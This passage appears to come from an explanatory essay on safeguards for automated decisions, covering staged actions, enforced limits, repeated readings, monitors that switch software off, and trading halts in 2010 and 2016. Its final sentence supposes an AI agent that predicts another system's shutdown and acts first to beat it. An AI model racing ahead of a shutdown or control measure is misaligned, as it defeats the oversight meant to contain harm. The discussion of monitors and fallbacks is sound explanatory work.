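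### Small steps and second readings

An agent can also start with an action that does little harm if the forecast is wrong. It could open the gate by a tenth, measure the river downstream, and then decide whether to open it further. Similarly, in the Bangladesh flood scheme, an early forecast triggered only phone calls, and a later one triggered the release of the money. But a small first step may be too small. If the reservoir needs all of the next six hours to make room, a cautious first hour leaves the town with less protection.

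Small steps also add up, so they need a limit on the total. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders into the stock market while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million in less than an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, found that the account holding the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that pointed to the fault, and nobody acted on them. An automatically enforced limit would have stopped the trading without staff having to act, although it would also delay large legitimate trades.

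Waiting works best when it produces new evidence. In the MADIT-RIT trial, defibrillators that waited before treating dangerous rhythms gave many of them time to stop on their own. Software can apply the same idea by requiring two readings in a row above the threshold before acting. If each reading has a 10% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of two false alarms in a row is 1%. But if the false alarm comes from a jammed sensor, the second reading will be as wrong as the first, so waiting won't help.

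Waiting for a second reading delays action by one interval when the danger is real. That hardly matters at a dam with readings every minute, but with forecasts every six hours the delay could last the whole night.

### Software that switches itself off

A monitor can compare forecasts with outcomes and shut the system down when they no longer match. Suppose a bank's software gives each of a stream of payments a 10% chance of being fraudulent, and the bank wants to know if the true rate has risen to 20%:

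1. The monitor starts with a score of 1.
2. After each fraud, it doubles the score, because a fraud is twice as likely if the rate is 20%.
3. After each honest payment, it multiplies the score by 8/9, the ratio of 80% to 90%.
4. If the score reaches 100, the software stops acting on its forecasts.

If the 10% rate is correct, the score has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the monitor runs. If the true rate is 20%, the score reaches 100 after about 110 payments on average. A large bank handles that many in moments, but may wait weeks for customers to report the frauds.

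For rare disasters, the monitor is as short of data as any other test. If the plant's forecasts are always 1% and the true rate is 2%, the monitor needs about 1,250 mornings on average to detect the error, during which about 25 floods would reach the plant. An operator can get an earlier warning by checking whether inputs such as today's weather resemble anything in the training data, but an unusual input doesn't prove that the forecast is wrong.

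If the dam's gate prevents a flood, a simple monitor could record the forecast as wrong and switch off a system that was working. The software also needs a safe fallback. When the Michigan hospital paused its sepsis alerts, nurses were still looking after the patients, but an automatic shutdown at an unstaffed dam would leave the gate wherever it happened to be.

### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, an automatic pause stopped trading in futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index for five seconds. Earlier that afternoon, when investors in American markets were already nervous, an investment firm's program had begun to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by how much other people were trading, regardless of price. According to the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, high-speed traders bought many of the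 contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the contracts at 2:45:28 p.m. because the price was falling steeply and the next trades could have moved it too far. Trading resumed five seconds later. By then some of the pressure to sell had eased and more buyers had appeared. The price steadied and soon began to recover.

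Nobody could have reviewed a forecast in that time. The pause helped by breaking a loop in which each program reacted to the others, and by giving new orders time to arrive. But this is only one event, and the price might have turned without the pause. The pause covered only the futures, and the prices of many individual shares kept collapsing for several minutes. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' prices moments before. Exchanges later cancelled those trades.

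Pauses can make a panic worse if traders can predict them. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in a leading index and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits that day and again on 7 January, when it hit the second only a couple of minutes after the first pause ended. The rule gave investors a reason to rush, because anyone who waited risked being unable to sell until the next day. Regulators suspended it that evening. Traders had much less chance to act before the 2010 halt. An AI agent that can predict when another system will shut down has the same reason to act first as the investors in China had, and it can act much faster.
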